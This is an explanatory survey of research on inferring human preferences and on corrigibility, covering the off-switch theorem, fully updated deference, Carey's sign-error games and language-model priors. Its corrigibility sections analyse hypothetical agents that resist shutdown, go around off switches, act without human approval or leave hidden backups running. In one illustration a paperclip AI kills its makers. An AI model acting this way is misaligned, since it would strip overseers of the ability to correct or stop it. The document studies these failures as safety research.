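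The intended explanation and its exact reverse are provably about equally simple in any reasonable programming language, because two minus signs turn one into the other. If the minus signs took 10 bits to encode, the prior would favour the intended version by about 1,000 to 1. That margin is useful, but it depends on the language, and the agent can never improve it by learning more.

### Why better prediction isn't enough

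Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a program with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem, since a real agent would have less data and computing power, but he considers it wide open.

Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an agent imitate her. People want superhuman agents to make better decisions than they do, and to do that, an agent has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes.

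Suppose someone eats salad for lunch on 60% of days and pizza on the other 40%. Perhaps she wants to eat salad every day but sometimes gives in to temptation. Perhaps she enjoys variety, or prefers pizza and orders salad when her colleagues are watching. An agent could predict all her lunches correctly and still not know whether to serve her salad, pizza or a mixture.

Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that writing one would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Engineers can't train one in the usual way either, because predictive accuracy doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. Cognitive science might provide the answer, but he thinks it's more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. If researchers asked what the brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive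 success, which isn't the goal people want to give a machine.

An agent that could examine the brain would have evidence beyond behaviour. In the poker example, it might find that the player calculates her chances from the cards and not from her opponent's manner, which would suggest that she wants the money. But it would have to know that the part of her brain it was examining estimates her chances of winning.

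On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell describes a pattern of neural activity that reliably predicts what someone will do next. The pattern might be her anticipation of ice cream, which represents a goal, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes and can't stop. An agent can learn what the pattern causes, but he says it can't determine from observation whether the pattern represents a goal or triggers a tic unless it has another source of information about what is good for her.

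She might complain about the tic or see a doctor about it, and most people would take that as decisive evidence that she doesn't want it. An agent could draw the same conclusion, provided it assumes that her complaints express her wishes better than the tic does.

### How modest the assumptions can be

The missing assumptions can be short and simple. If the agent assumes that the poker player usually picks the option that is better for her, it can rule out that she wants to lose. If it also assumes that her choices respond to what is at stake, it can rule out pure habit.

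People seem to rely on assumptions like these all the time. They judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would let an agent infer the rest from enough data.

A model of human planning can help infer what people want. People often recognise a goal even when someone fails to reach it, and *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, describes a program designed to do the same. The program models a person as planning for a while, acting and then planning again, so it can attribute a mistake to limited planning.

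*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the connection between behaviour and rewards from examples. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks where they know the reward or can label it, then train a program to recover the reward from the behaviour. For instance, they could pay people fixed amounts to play a game and record how they play. The program can then learn people's typical mistakes without anyone describing them.

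This replaces a written model of human error with the assumption that people make similar mistakes on other tasks. That assumption is plausible for two similar games, but much less certain for choices about a career or the future of a city.

Modest assumptions are also better at ruling out absurd explanations than plausible ones. All three explanations of the salad lunches describe someone fairly rational. An agent could choose between them by assuming that people choose their best option more often than any other, but it would then serve salad every day, even to someone who wanted variety.

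### Teaching the agent on purpose

The person at lunch could also tell the agent what she wants, as the human in an assistance game can. Some people already teach machines on purpose. Hadfield-Menell knows users of recommender systems who avoid clicking on things because the system would show them more of the same. He has trained many robots, and says he can give them better information because he knows which mistakes their inference is likely to make. Language depends on this kind of cooperation. He points out that under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a person who talks to a machine only shows it how she would like it to talk.

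What a human teaches a robot about her preferences is useful only if she is honest. Benavoli and colleagues model assistance as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message about it. They prove that, in the versions they study, the human has no incentive to lie about her preferences, because the robot is trying to satisfy them.

Teaching doesn't refute the planner theorem, because what a person says is also behaviour. A planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants would fit her words perfectly. But the agent now only has to assume that this person is trying to inform it, and roughly how she does so, which is easier to defend than assumptions about how people go wrong in every part of their lives. Designers can train her and use questions with known answers to test whether the agent understands her.

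However, she can teach the agent only what she knows. If she doesn't know whether she eats pizza from weakness or for pleasure, she can't tell the agent, even if she wants to help.

### Learning about biases through experiments

An agent can also arrange situations that reveal people's biases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compare what it can learn this way with what it can learn by watching. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, each of which succeeds with some fixed probability, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of them. If she recognises a share u of real successes and mistakes a share v of failures for successes, an option with a true success rate of μ seems to her to have a rate of

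ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

With u at 0.9 and v at 0.3, an option that succeeds half the time seems to her to succeed 60% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the users' choices cannot tell the two users apart, however long it watches. The classifiers they trained on the choices were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

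An observer who also saw the real results could tell the two users apart, and a superhuman agent would be good at discovering facts like these. That ability would help less if "success" meant how much the user enjoyed something, because nobody else could check whether she had misperceived her own enjoyment.

An observer can intervene to reveal confirmation bias, which makes a user discount failures of an option she already believes in. The observer makes that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives it up, but a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to identify about 95% of users correctly if both types were equally common. When users were free to choose other options, reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds.

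The test doesn't work for every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success perceives a forced failure just as an unbiased user would, so forcing failures can't reveal her bias. Biechy and colleagues also consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that systems should never fabricate results. Their guarantee applies only when the user fits one of the models they specified, so the observer still needs to know what kinds of bias to look for.

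People may also behave suboptimally because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a program that watches such a person. If her choices improve until her average loss approaches zero, the program can find her best option by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But no program can be sure of learning her full reward. Someone who settles on thrillers may never show whether she prefers comedies to documentaries, so the program would have no basis for choosing between them when there are no thrillers left.

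The program can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes of a predictable kind. Suppose she eventually picks thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%. If the program knows she follows the standard noisy model with β at 1, it can work out that she values thrillers 1 point above comedies and comedies 1 point above documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program can recover the full reward in this way, once someone has fixed the total of all the values. This method depends on knowing β and on her following the model, and her choices alone can't guarantee either.

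### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An agent may not need to single out one reward if all the rewards that fit the evidence lead to the same decisions. Identifiability is how far unlimited evidence would narrow the set of possible rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, even with a correct model of how an expert chooses, her behaviour identifies her reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state.

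Suppose one reward scores a hiker's route by its difficulty, and another also adds a point for every metre she climbs and subtracts one for every metre she descends. If every route runs from the same village to the same hut, the extra points always add up to the same total. The two rewards differ at almost every step, but the same route is best under both.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity is harmless if the person follows one of the standard noisy models exactly and the agent acts in the same environment with the same discount rate. All the rewards that fit the person's complete behaviour then rank every possible way of acting in the same order.

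This protection disappears if the environment changes. Suppose a path leads to a meadow half the time and to a bog half the time, and a person's choices show she values taking it at 0 on average. She may value both places at 0, or the meadow at 100 and the bog at −100, or the reverse. If the chance of reaching the meadow rises to 51%, the path's value to her is 0, 2 or −2, respectively. With stakes of 10,000 instead of 100, the last two values would be 200 and −200.

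Skalse and Abate prove that any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can make a reward that fits behaviour in the old environment as wrong as possible in the new one. Changing the discount rate can do the same in almost any environment. This can happen even when the agent's model of the person is correct, so it is a separate problem from the modelling errors discussed earlier.

More varied data can solve this problem. If the agent also sees how the person values the path when the meadow has a 51% chance, it has two equations for two unknown values. If the path is worth 0 at 50% and 2 at 51%, the meadow is worth 100 and the bog −100. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing optimal behaviour in enough environments resolves this kind of ambiguity, but it doesn't resolve the one they describe, because someone who wanted the bog and always chose badly would produce the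 same data in every environment.

Inferred rewards can be very useful when conditions stay much the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Economists extrapolate further from their data. One team inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Such predictions depend on the assumption that buyers choose rationally. The economists also need that assumption to say whether a reform makes people better off.

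### What intelligence can supply

A more intelligent agent can predict behaviour more accurately, think of more explanations for it and design better experiments to choose between them. It can also discover where people have their facts wrong. If someone takes a drug because she wrongly believes it works, the agent can find out that it doesn't and infer that she would stop taking it if she knew. But the agent still has to assume that the choice she would make with better information is a better guide to her wishes than the one she made.

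The agent might learn such assumptions from people's judgements about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the fact that these judgements often agree, and a superhuman agent could collect and compare millions of them. But the judgements don't always agree. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In others, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational, some changed their minds after hearing an argument, and reordering the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

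An agent could predict all this variation and still need a rule for deciding whose judgement counts, and when. Someone trying to give up smoking might ask her assistant in the morning to hide her cigarettes, then demand them back in the evening. The assistant may have foreseen both requests, but it can't determine from its data which one to obey. Its designers could settle this with one short rule, such as giving priority to requests she makes when she is calm. Such a rule would save them from having to describe everything she values, but they would have to be right that her calm requests reflect what she wants.

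## Whether an uncertain agent stays correctable

Designers who tell an assistant to put calm requests first may later discover that the rule was wrong, or that they made mistakes in the prior, the reward space or the designer model. Such mistakes matter much less if people can still fix them while the agent is running. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

Proponents hope that uncertainty about the reward will make an agent corrigible. They rely on the off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which shows that an uncertain robot prefers to wait for a human who judges correctly. But the theorem assumes a game in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of new information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this weakness themselves. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may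 prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky develops this objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an agent with three equally likely candidate rewards whose best outcomes are very different. To put numbers on his example, suppose each reward gives 1 to its own best outcome and 0 to the other two. People know which reward is correct, but they are less capable than the agent and would achieve only 0.5 by themselves. If the agent watched them for a while, it would identify the correct reward 90% of the time.

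| Agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess a reward and pursue it | 0.33 |
| Shut down and leave people to pursue their goal | 0.5 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn from people, then act | 0.9 |

If the agent had only the first two options, it would let people shut it down, even though it considers them half as capable as itself. More candidate rewards would strengthen its reason to defer. With a thousand equally likely rewards that conflict in the same way, a guess would be worth 0.001, so people would only have to do better than that. The option of learning first removes this reason to defer. The agent does best if it stays on, studies people until it knows what they want, and then stops deferring to them.

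The agent also has a reason to resist correction before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Yudkowsky therefore expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to be no more corrigible at the start than it would be after seeing all the evidence.

In this example, people benefit from the agent's resistance, since they get 0.9 on average instead of 0.5. But resistance can harm them if the agent's prior leaves out the true reward. Suppose people want a fourth outcome, and the best outcomes under the agent's three candidates are all worth 0 to them. The agent still expects 0.9 from avoiding shutdown, but people get 0 instead of 0.5. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When its makers try to switch it off,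 it asks for their favourite colour, kills them and makes paperclips in that colour.

### Uncertainty that evidence can't resolve

Designers might try to keep the agent deferring to people by making it believe that it can't learn the reward from watching them. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. The agent defers because it expects people to act differently depending on which reward is correct, so it can learn from what they do. If people would act the same way under every candidate reward, and those actions scored fairly well under all of them, a more capable agent could probably find a plan that scored even better and carry it out itself.

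An agent might also have doubts that no possible observation would settle. Suppose it has gathered all the evidence it can and still gives its three candidates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. As with the vase, it then acts on the average and scores every plan by

0.5 × R₁ + 0.3 × R₂ + 0.2 × R₃

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the plan's scores under the three rewards. The agent doesn't expect these weights to change, so the formula is in effect a fixed reward. The agent therefore has a reason to stop people from editing its prior, because an agent with a different prior would pursue plans that score worse by the current formula.

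Yudkowsky thinks a corrigible agent would have to believe that its reasoning about the reward will go wrong even after it takes every warning into account, and that people will do better without it. This kind of doubt is unusual because an agent that receives a warning ordinarily revises its beliefs and then trusts the revised ones. Arbital compares the problem to a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be wrong. Yudkowsky suggests the puzzle only as a starting point for research.

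### Russell's replies

In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell answered Yudkowsky by pointing out that "do nothing, keep observing" is also an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. A robot that only observes may be blocking a railway line or using up scarce resources. Unless it is certain that observing is harmless, it should let people decide whether it may continue.

This reply works if the true reward is among the agent's candidates. In the three-reward example, a rational person would let the agent continue, because she would expect 0.9 instead of 0.5. If she reaches for the switch anyway, the obvious explanation is that she wants something the agent has never considered. But the agent has no such hypothesis, so it has to explain her behaviour some other way, for instance as a mistake.

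Russell also objected that the prior in the paperclip example assigns zero probability to everything people might really want. He thought a prior that left out the exact truth could still include something close to it. If the closest candidate gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without the agent.

He measured closeness by results, but designers can only inspect the formula, which may look almost right even though it omits something people value. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can yet write a learning rule that comes so close, and he adds that even a perfect rule would not make the agent corrigible. People would never need to correct an agent that had the perfect rule, but if they had left out a line of code, the agent would not let them add it.

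According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if this could happen, and Russell's works otherwise.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Vendrov thinks that the problem of fully updated deference is mostly the problem of a bad prior. He assumes that the prior includes the truth and considers an agent that refuses to be shut down because it believes shutdown would be bad for people. If the agent is right, refusing is not a mistake. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and more capable agents should have fewer of those. He also warns that developers may select systems more for their ability to act than for the accuracy of their beliefs.

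Another participant in the discussion replied that what the agent counts as a mistake depends partly on its prior. A more capable agent with the wrong prior would make fewer errors by its own standards but could still be wrong by people's.

Christiano replies that the bad prior, which Vendrov sets aside as a separate problem, is the case many researchers wanted corrigibility to handle. They expect the prior to be wrong, or expect that no amount of data will settle what people want. They hoped that a corrigible agent would be safe anyway, so that they wouldn't have to solve value learning. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty about the reward can't provide that safety.

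Christiano suggests that an agent could also become corrigible by learning that people want to be able to correct it, just as it learns their other everyday preferences. It would then accept correction because people want it to, and this reason would remain after it was no longer uncertain. He finds it plausible that narrow value learning could achieve this, but the agent's safety would then come from the preference it had learned rather than from its uncertainty.

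### Whether people should want endless deference

In a 2026 online discussion, one participant argued that no rational agent could meet Yudkowsky's demand that it let people change its mind indefinitely without ever concluding that they are confused or lying. On this view, corrigibility is like training wheels, which a fallible agent needs until it is well informed. The participant added that a Bayesian agent always remains correctable, because enough contrary evidence can reverse any conclusion. If people's behaviour looked like a one-in-a-billion coincidence, a good reasoner would suspect that it had overlooked a hypothesis and look for it.

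Whether this works depends on how the agent interprets people's protests. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an agent that puts the odds at a billion to one that someone prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. She tells it that she wants chocolate. If the agent thinks a chocolate lover is three times as likely to say this as a vanilla lover, 19 independent protests are enough to tip the odds towards chocolate. But it may believe that vanilla lovers are embarrassed by their plain taste and protest just as often. Each protest then leaves the odds unchanged, so she can never change the agent's mind. Even a long run of protests won't surprise the agent, because its theory predicted them.

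Bayes' rule doesn't include a search for missing hypotheses, so designers would have to add one. The agent would then search only when people did something its existing hypotheses couldn't explain.

The participant was responding to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post arguing that a corrigible agent's "understanding that it may be flawed" has to persist through everything else it learns. It is easy to write a toy prior that never revises one particular belief, but much harder to build such a fixed belief into a general reasoner that must become confident about most other things.

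The post also argues that testing is unlikely to find the flaws. It compares AI developers to engineers who have to build an ocean-going cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The engineers can fix every leak they see, but they need a theory of storms and rust to know whether the ship will survive ten years at sea.

### A robot with a sign error

Even if the true reward is in the prior, a programming error can stop the robot from using it correctly. Carey shows this with several small games. In the first, a robot can take a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either gains her 2 or loses her 50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do, and the robot treats her order as evidence about θ.

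There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are larger than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, even if it learns the exact value of θ.

The error does serious harm when θ is 1, which happens half the time, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50. This contributes −2.5 to the human's average result. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her average is negative whatever strategy she uses.

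Carey then adds an off switch and several refinements. In the successful cases, the human first orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Programmers hard-code obedience to the order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
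| Same, but the robot can go around the switch | Goes around it | Negative |
| Robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
| Robot gets compensation for shutting down, and going around has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| Same compensation, but going around has a small benefit | Goes around it | Negative |

The hard-coded stop works because it doesn't depend on the robot's reward. The robot works properly 90% of the time, and then it takes the safe action and earns 1. When it is faulty, it shuts down and earns 0. But the faulty robot knows about the stop, so it avoids any situation where the human could use it.

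The compensation in the last two rows gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing. Once it reaches the switch, it has no reason to disobey. But before then, even a tiny benefit from another route would make it go around the switch. Carey thinks such a benefit is realistic, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts or computing power.

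The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to these games because it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about the reward. The 10% error rate is made up. Vendrov also points out that a bug in the code could defeat almost any approach to alignment. Carey accepts that some part of the program has to work, but objects that a robot which obeys only because of what it infers needs its entire prior and reward model to be free of critical errors, even when something has gone wrong and people need the switch.

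### When people make mistakes and questions cost time

The theorem can also fail for a robot without bugs. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so the average is 40. If she always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 40.5, so the assistant asks.

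Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%, and the assistant books the hotel without her approval.

The general condition for deferring is

ε < L / (G + L)

Here L is the average loss the robot would cause by acting when it shouldn't, and G is the average gain from acting when it should, both averaged over all cases. In the hotel example, L is 0.5 and G is 40.5. A better-informed assistant might put the range at −1 to 99. L would then fall to 0.005, and the assistant would stop asking if more than about one answer in 10,000 was misleading. So a more confident robot stops asking at a lower rate of human error.

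A robot can value information without being willing to obey. With a 2% error rate, the assistant loses nothing by listening to its owner, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth calls this "cold comfort". Ignoring her is reasonable if the assistant has a good prior but dangerous if the prior is strange, so designers still have to worry about the prior, which the off switch was supposed to make unnecessary.

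Some agents may avoid the information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can prefer not to see evidence that might mislead it, so the risk-averse planning that protected Alice's robot from lava could also weaken a robot's incentive to ask. An agent that is uncertain whether it will update its beliefs correctly may also refuse free information. Neth expects advanced agents to be uncertain about this because exact updating is computationally intractable.

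Rachel Freedman and Gleave tested three other assumptions of the off-switch game in 2022. They first let the game run for many rounds. Suppose a robot has two possible actions and 100 rounds. It proposes one action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other may be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" can restore its obedience. A rational human would say "wait" if the other action were worth trying, so the robot can infer from an order to shut down that it has nothing useful left to do.

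They also considered human errors and the burden of being asked. In the earlier example of a robot that was 99% sure its action was good, asking raised the expected value by 0.2. If the interruption lowers the value to the human by more than that, the robot does better to act without asking. Many people would prefer that it did, since a household robot that asked permission before touching each cup would be of little use.

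Freedman and Gleave found that their disobedient robots usually paused, gathered more information or did something cautious. They were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. This supports the proponents' hope that an agent can fall short of strict corrigibility without causing a disaster, although these robots had a correct model of the possible rewards.

### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

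A superhuman agent will often know facts that its overseers don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows how this affects deference, using the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

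| Computer | Value of running old code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on version 2.0, since running code of unknown type is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0. The average result is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1 for old code and 2.5 for modern code, or 1.75 overall. So the best strategy bypasses the human when the code is old, even though she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

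Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the average result is 1. When she sees the whole number, the best strategy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. If the assistant can send only a limited message, allowing it to say more sometimes also makes it ask less.

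The paper also proves that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, and that if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. The second result is close to Yudkowsky's argument, since an agent that has learned all it can about people's preferences has little left to gain from their decisions.

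In all these games, the assistant bypasses the human only when this benefits them both on average. That is less reassuring if the payoff leaves out something she cares about. The games also last only one round, and it is an open question whether such examples are common in practice.

### Treating an action as a message

People can more easily correct an agent that understands they are trying to tell it something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person knows which shape she wants and moves first.

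A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. If she wants the side shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the mixed shape, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. A block at the side is therefore only twice as probable under the side shape. If b is the robot's prior probability for that shape, its posterior is at most

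2b / (1 + b)

This is below 50% whenever b is less than a third, and is 33% when b is 0.2, for example. The robot still believes she wants the mixed shape, so it puts its own block on top. If she starts by placing a block on top instead, the robot places one at the side. Either way it builds the mixed shape, and she can't stop it. The robot's prior included her true goal, but a single move could not provide enough evidence before the work was finished.

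Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes a person chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by placing her block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the side shape. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this after one move, provided its prior gave the side shape some probability. The proof covers games in which each goal has its own distinct signal and signalling has no downside for her.

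The robot can misunderstand someone who isn't signalling. A person who wants the mixed shape and isn't thinking about the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such robots still give people more control, because they respond more strongly to what people do. They tested the method only in calculations for the two-shape example. The method makes a robot much easier to correct when its prior is lopsided, but it can't help if the person wants a shape the robot has never considered.

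### Separating shutdown from values

Some researchers therefore want corrigibility to depend as little as possible on what the agent has inferred. Carey recommends a shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is small enough for programmers to verify completely. Even if the prior or the reward model contained large errors, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system using assistance games.

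*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch theorem applies only to an agent that is trying to do what the human wants, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, and neither prevents people from pressing it nor makes them do so. An extension covers any new agents that the original agent builds.

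*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable off-switch game and proves that a small set of reward functions is enough to make an agent corrigible in it. One part of the design penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. Benavoli and colleagues also treat shutdown separately, by including a shutdown instruction in every option in their version of the assistance game and requiring that people's preferences about shutdown don't depend on their other preferences.

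These proposals would let people replace a bad prior without relying on that prior to make the agent cooperate. But designers still have to define shutdown, and a capable agent might find a gap in the definition. As Arbital notes, the agent could leave a hidden backup running elsewhere while people watch the original computer switch off.

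## Whether a learned prior can replace a hand-written one

A separate shutdown mechanism would let people replace a bad prior after something has gone wrong. The newest reply to the regress argument is that designers needn't write the prior at all. Large language models, programs trained to predict human text, have already learned a great deal about what people value. Alice forgot about lava, but many sentences describe what it does to people and machines, so a model trained on them can predict that she wouldn't want her robot to drive into it.

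With a hand-written prior of 5% that lava has a weight of −10, Alice's robot crossed a lava cell to save one point. If a language model puts that probability at 99%, the average penalty is 9.9 points and the robot takes a long detour. Her proxy still contains no evidence about lava, so the posterior depends on the prior as much as before, but the prior now reflects what people have written about lava instead of a number chosen by hand.

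A language model could also add lava to the robot's list of features. Or it could serve as the designer model, estimating how often an engineer who hates lava would forget to mention it. Researchers have tried all of these roles, though their programs learned from choices, demonstrations and conversations instead of written rewards.

### Asking a model what people would pay

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a language model supply the prior for a program that learns a person's preferences from her choices. The program scores each option with a weighted sum and assumes, as IRD does, that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. Weights have no natural units, so a model has nothing to base them on. The researchers instead asked about trade-offs that people discuss, such as how many francs a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. If one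 franc of cost has a weight of −1, then

weight of one minute = −(francs per hour) / 60

If the model's output is 30 francs, each extra minute counts as half a franc. After some rescaling, the program puts a bell curve of fixed width around each weight and applies Bayes' rule as the person makes choices.

The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a person's choice before the program had any data on her choices. Each row covers 100 people. The uninformed prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and the survey prior comes from the choices of hundreds of other people who faced the same task.

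| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Survey prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US buyers | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, Chinese buyers | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model's prior beat the uninformed one every time, but on a score that also penalises confident mistakes, it was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. Most of its value came from general knowledge of the task, and on most datasets a description of the individual added little.

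The model was much worse at judging its own uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each answer, and had to widen these ranges by a factor of about 16 before the program learned as quickly as it did with their fixed width. Such overconfidence makes a prior very hard to correct. If the prior and the observation errors both follow bell curves, a prior that is 16 times too narrow needs 16², or 256, times as many observations to move halfway to the value the data indicate.

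### Features that nobody listed

A language model can suggest a missing feature that Bayes' rule can't add. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a program that uses a language model this way after a person corrects a robot. The person watches what the robot plans to do and types a complaint, for example that the robot mustn't spill coffee on their laptop. The language model adds the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronics and removes features that don't matter. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

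In one test grid, LavaLand, the robot had to avoid lava and a swamp but could ignore a meadow. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. Over seven scenarios on this grid and a kitchen grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on average, while a program that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

FLEX depends on somebody noticing the problem first. But Alice's robot encounters lava when she isn't watching, and the LavaLand experiment didn't test whether the language model would add lava if nobody had complained. The broadening step might help, since a complaint about a swamp could lead the model to cover other dangerous ground.

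Milli and colleagues recommended giving a robot too many features rather than too few, but irrelevant features can mislead a robot that has seen only a few demonstrations. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) described a robot arm and its surroundings with 19 numbers and had a language model mark the ones that mattered for each instruction. Training then penalised the learned reward for depending on the others. A method that used the instructions without this marking needed 4.7 times as much data on average to perform as well.

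The model often marked the wrong numbers. When the instruction was clear, 79% of the numbers it marked were relevant. When the instruction was vague, such as "Stay away" with no object, only 53% were, and the model missed about 9% of the relevant ones. The robot coped with these errors because the penalty only discouraged it from using unmarked numbers. A version that deleted them did poorly. Similarly, data can correct a prior that gives the truth a low probability, but not one that gives it a probability of zero.

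### Predicting what a person would do

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) used a language model in place of a hand-written model of human behaviour. In its main example, someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant to see whether a Japanese one is open, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. An observer should conclude that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

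The language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimated how likely each of her moves would be under each one, so nobody had to choose a value of β or write a formula for how diners behave. An ordinary program then applied Bayes' rule, which gave the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. When GPT-4o judged the hypotheses directly, it gave the right one only 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have had if all 20 were equally likely.

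*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models update their beliefs inaccurately when they answer at once, but that modern models almost match Bayes' rule in a game of twenty questions if they can reason first. Good updating still requires a good prior, however. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with biased coins and found that they departed from Bayes' rule mainly because of poor priors, and much less because of faulty updating. Coins are very different from human values, but the prior is what designers would want the model to supply.

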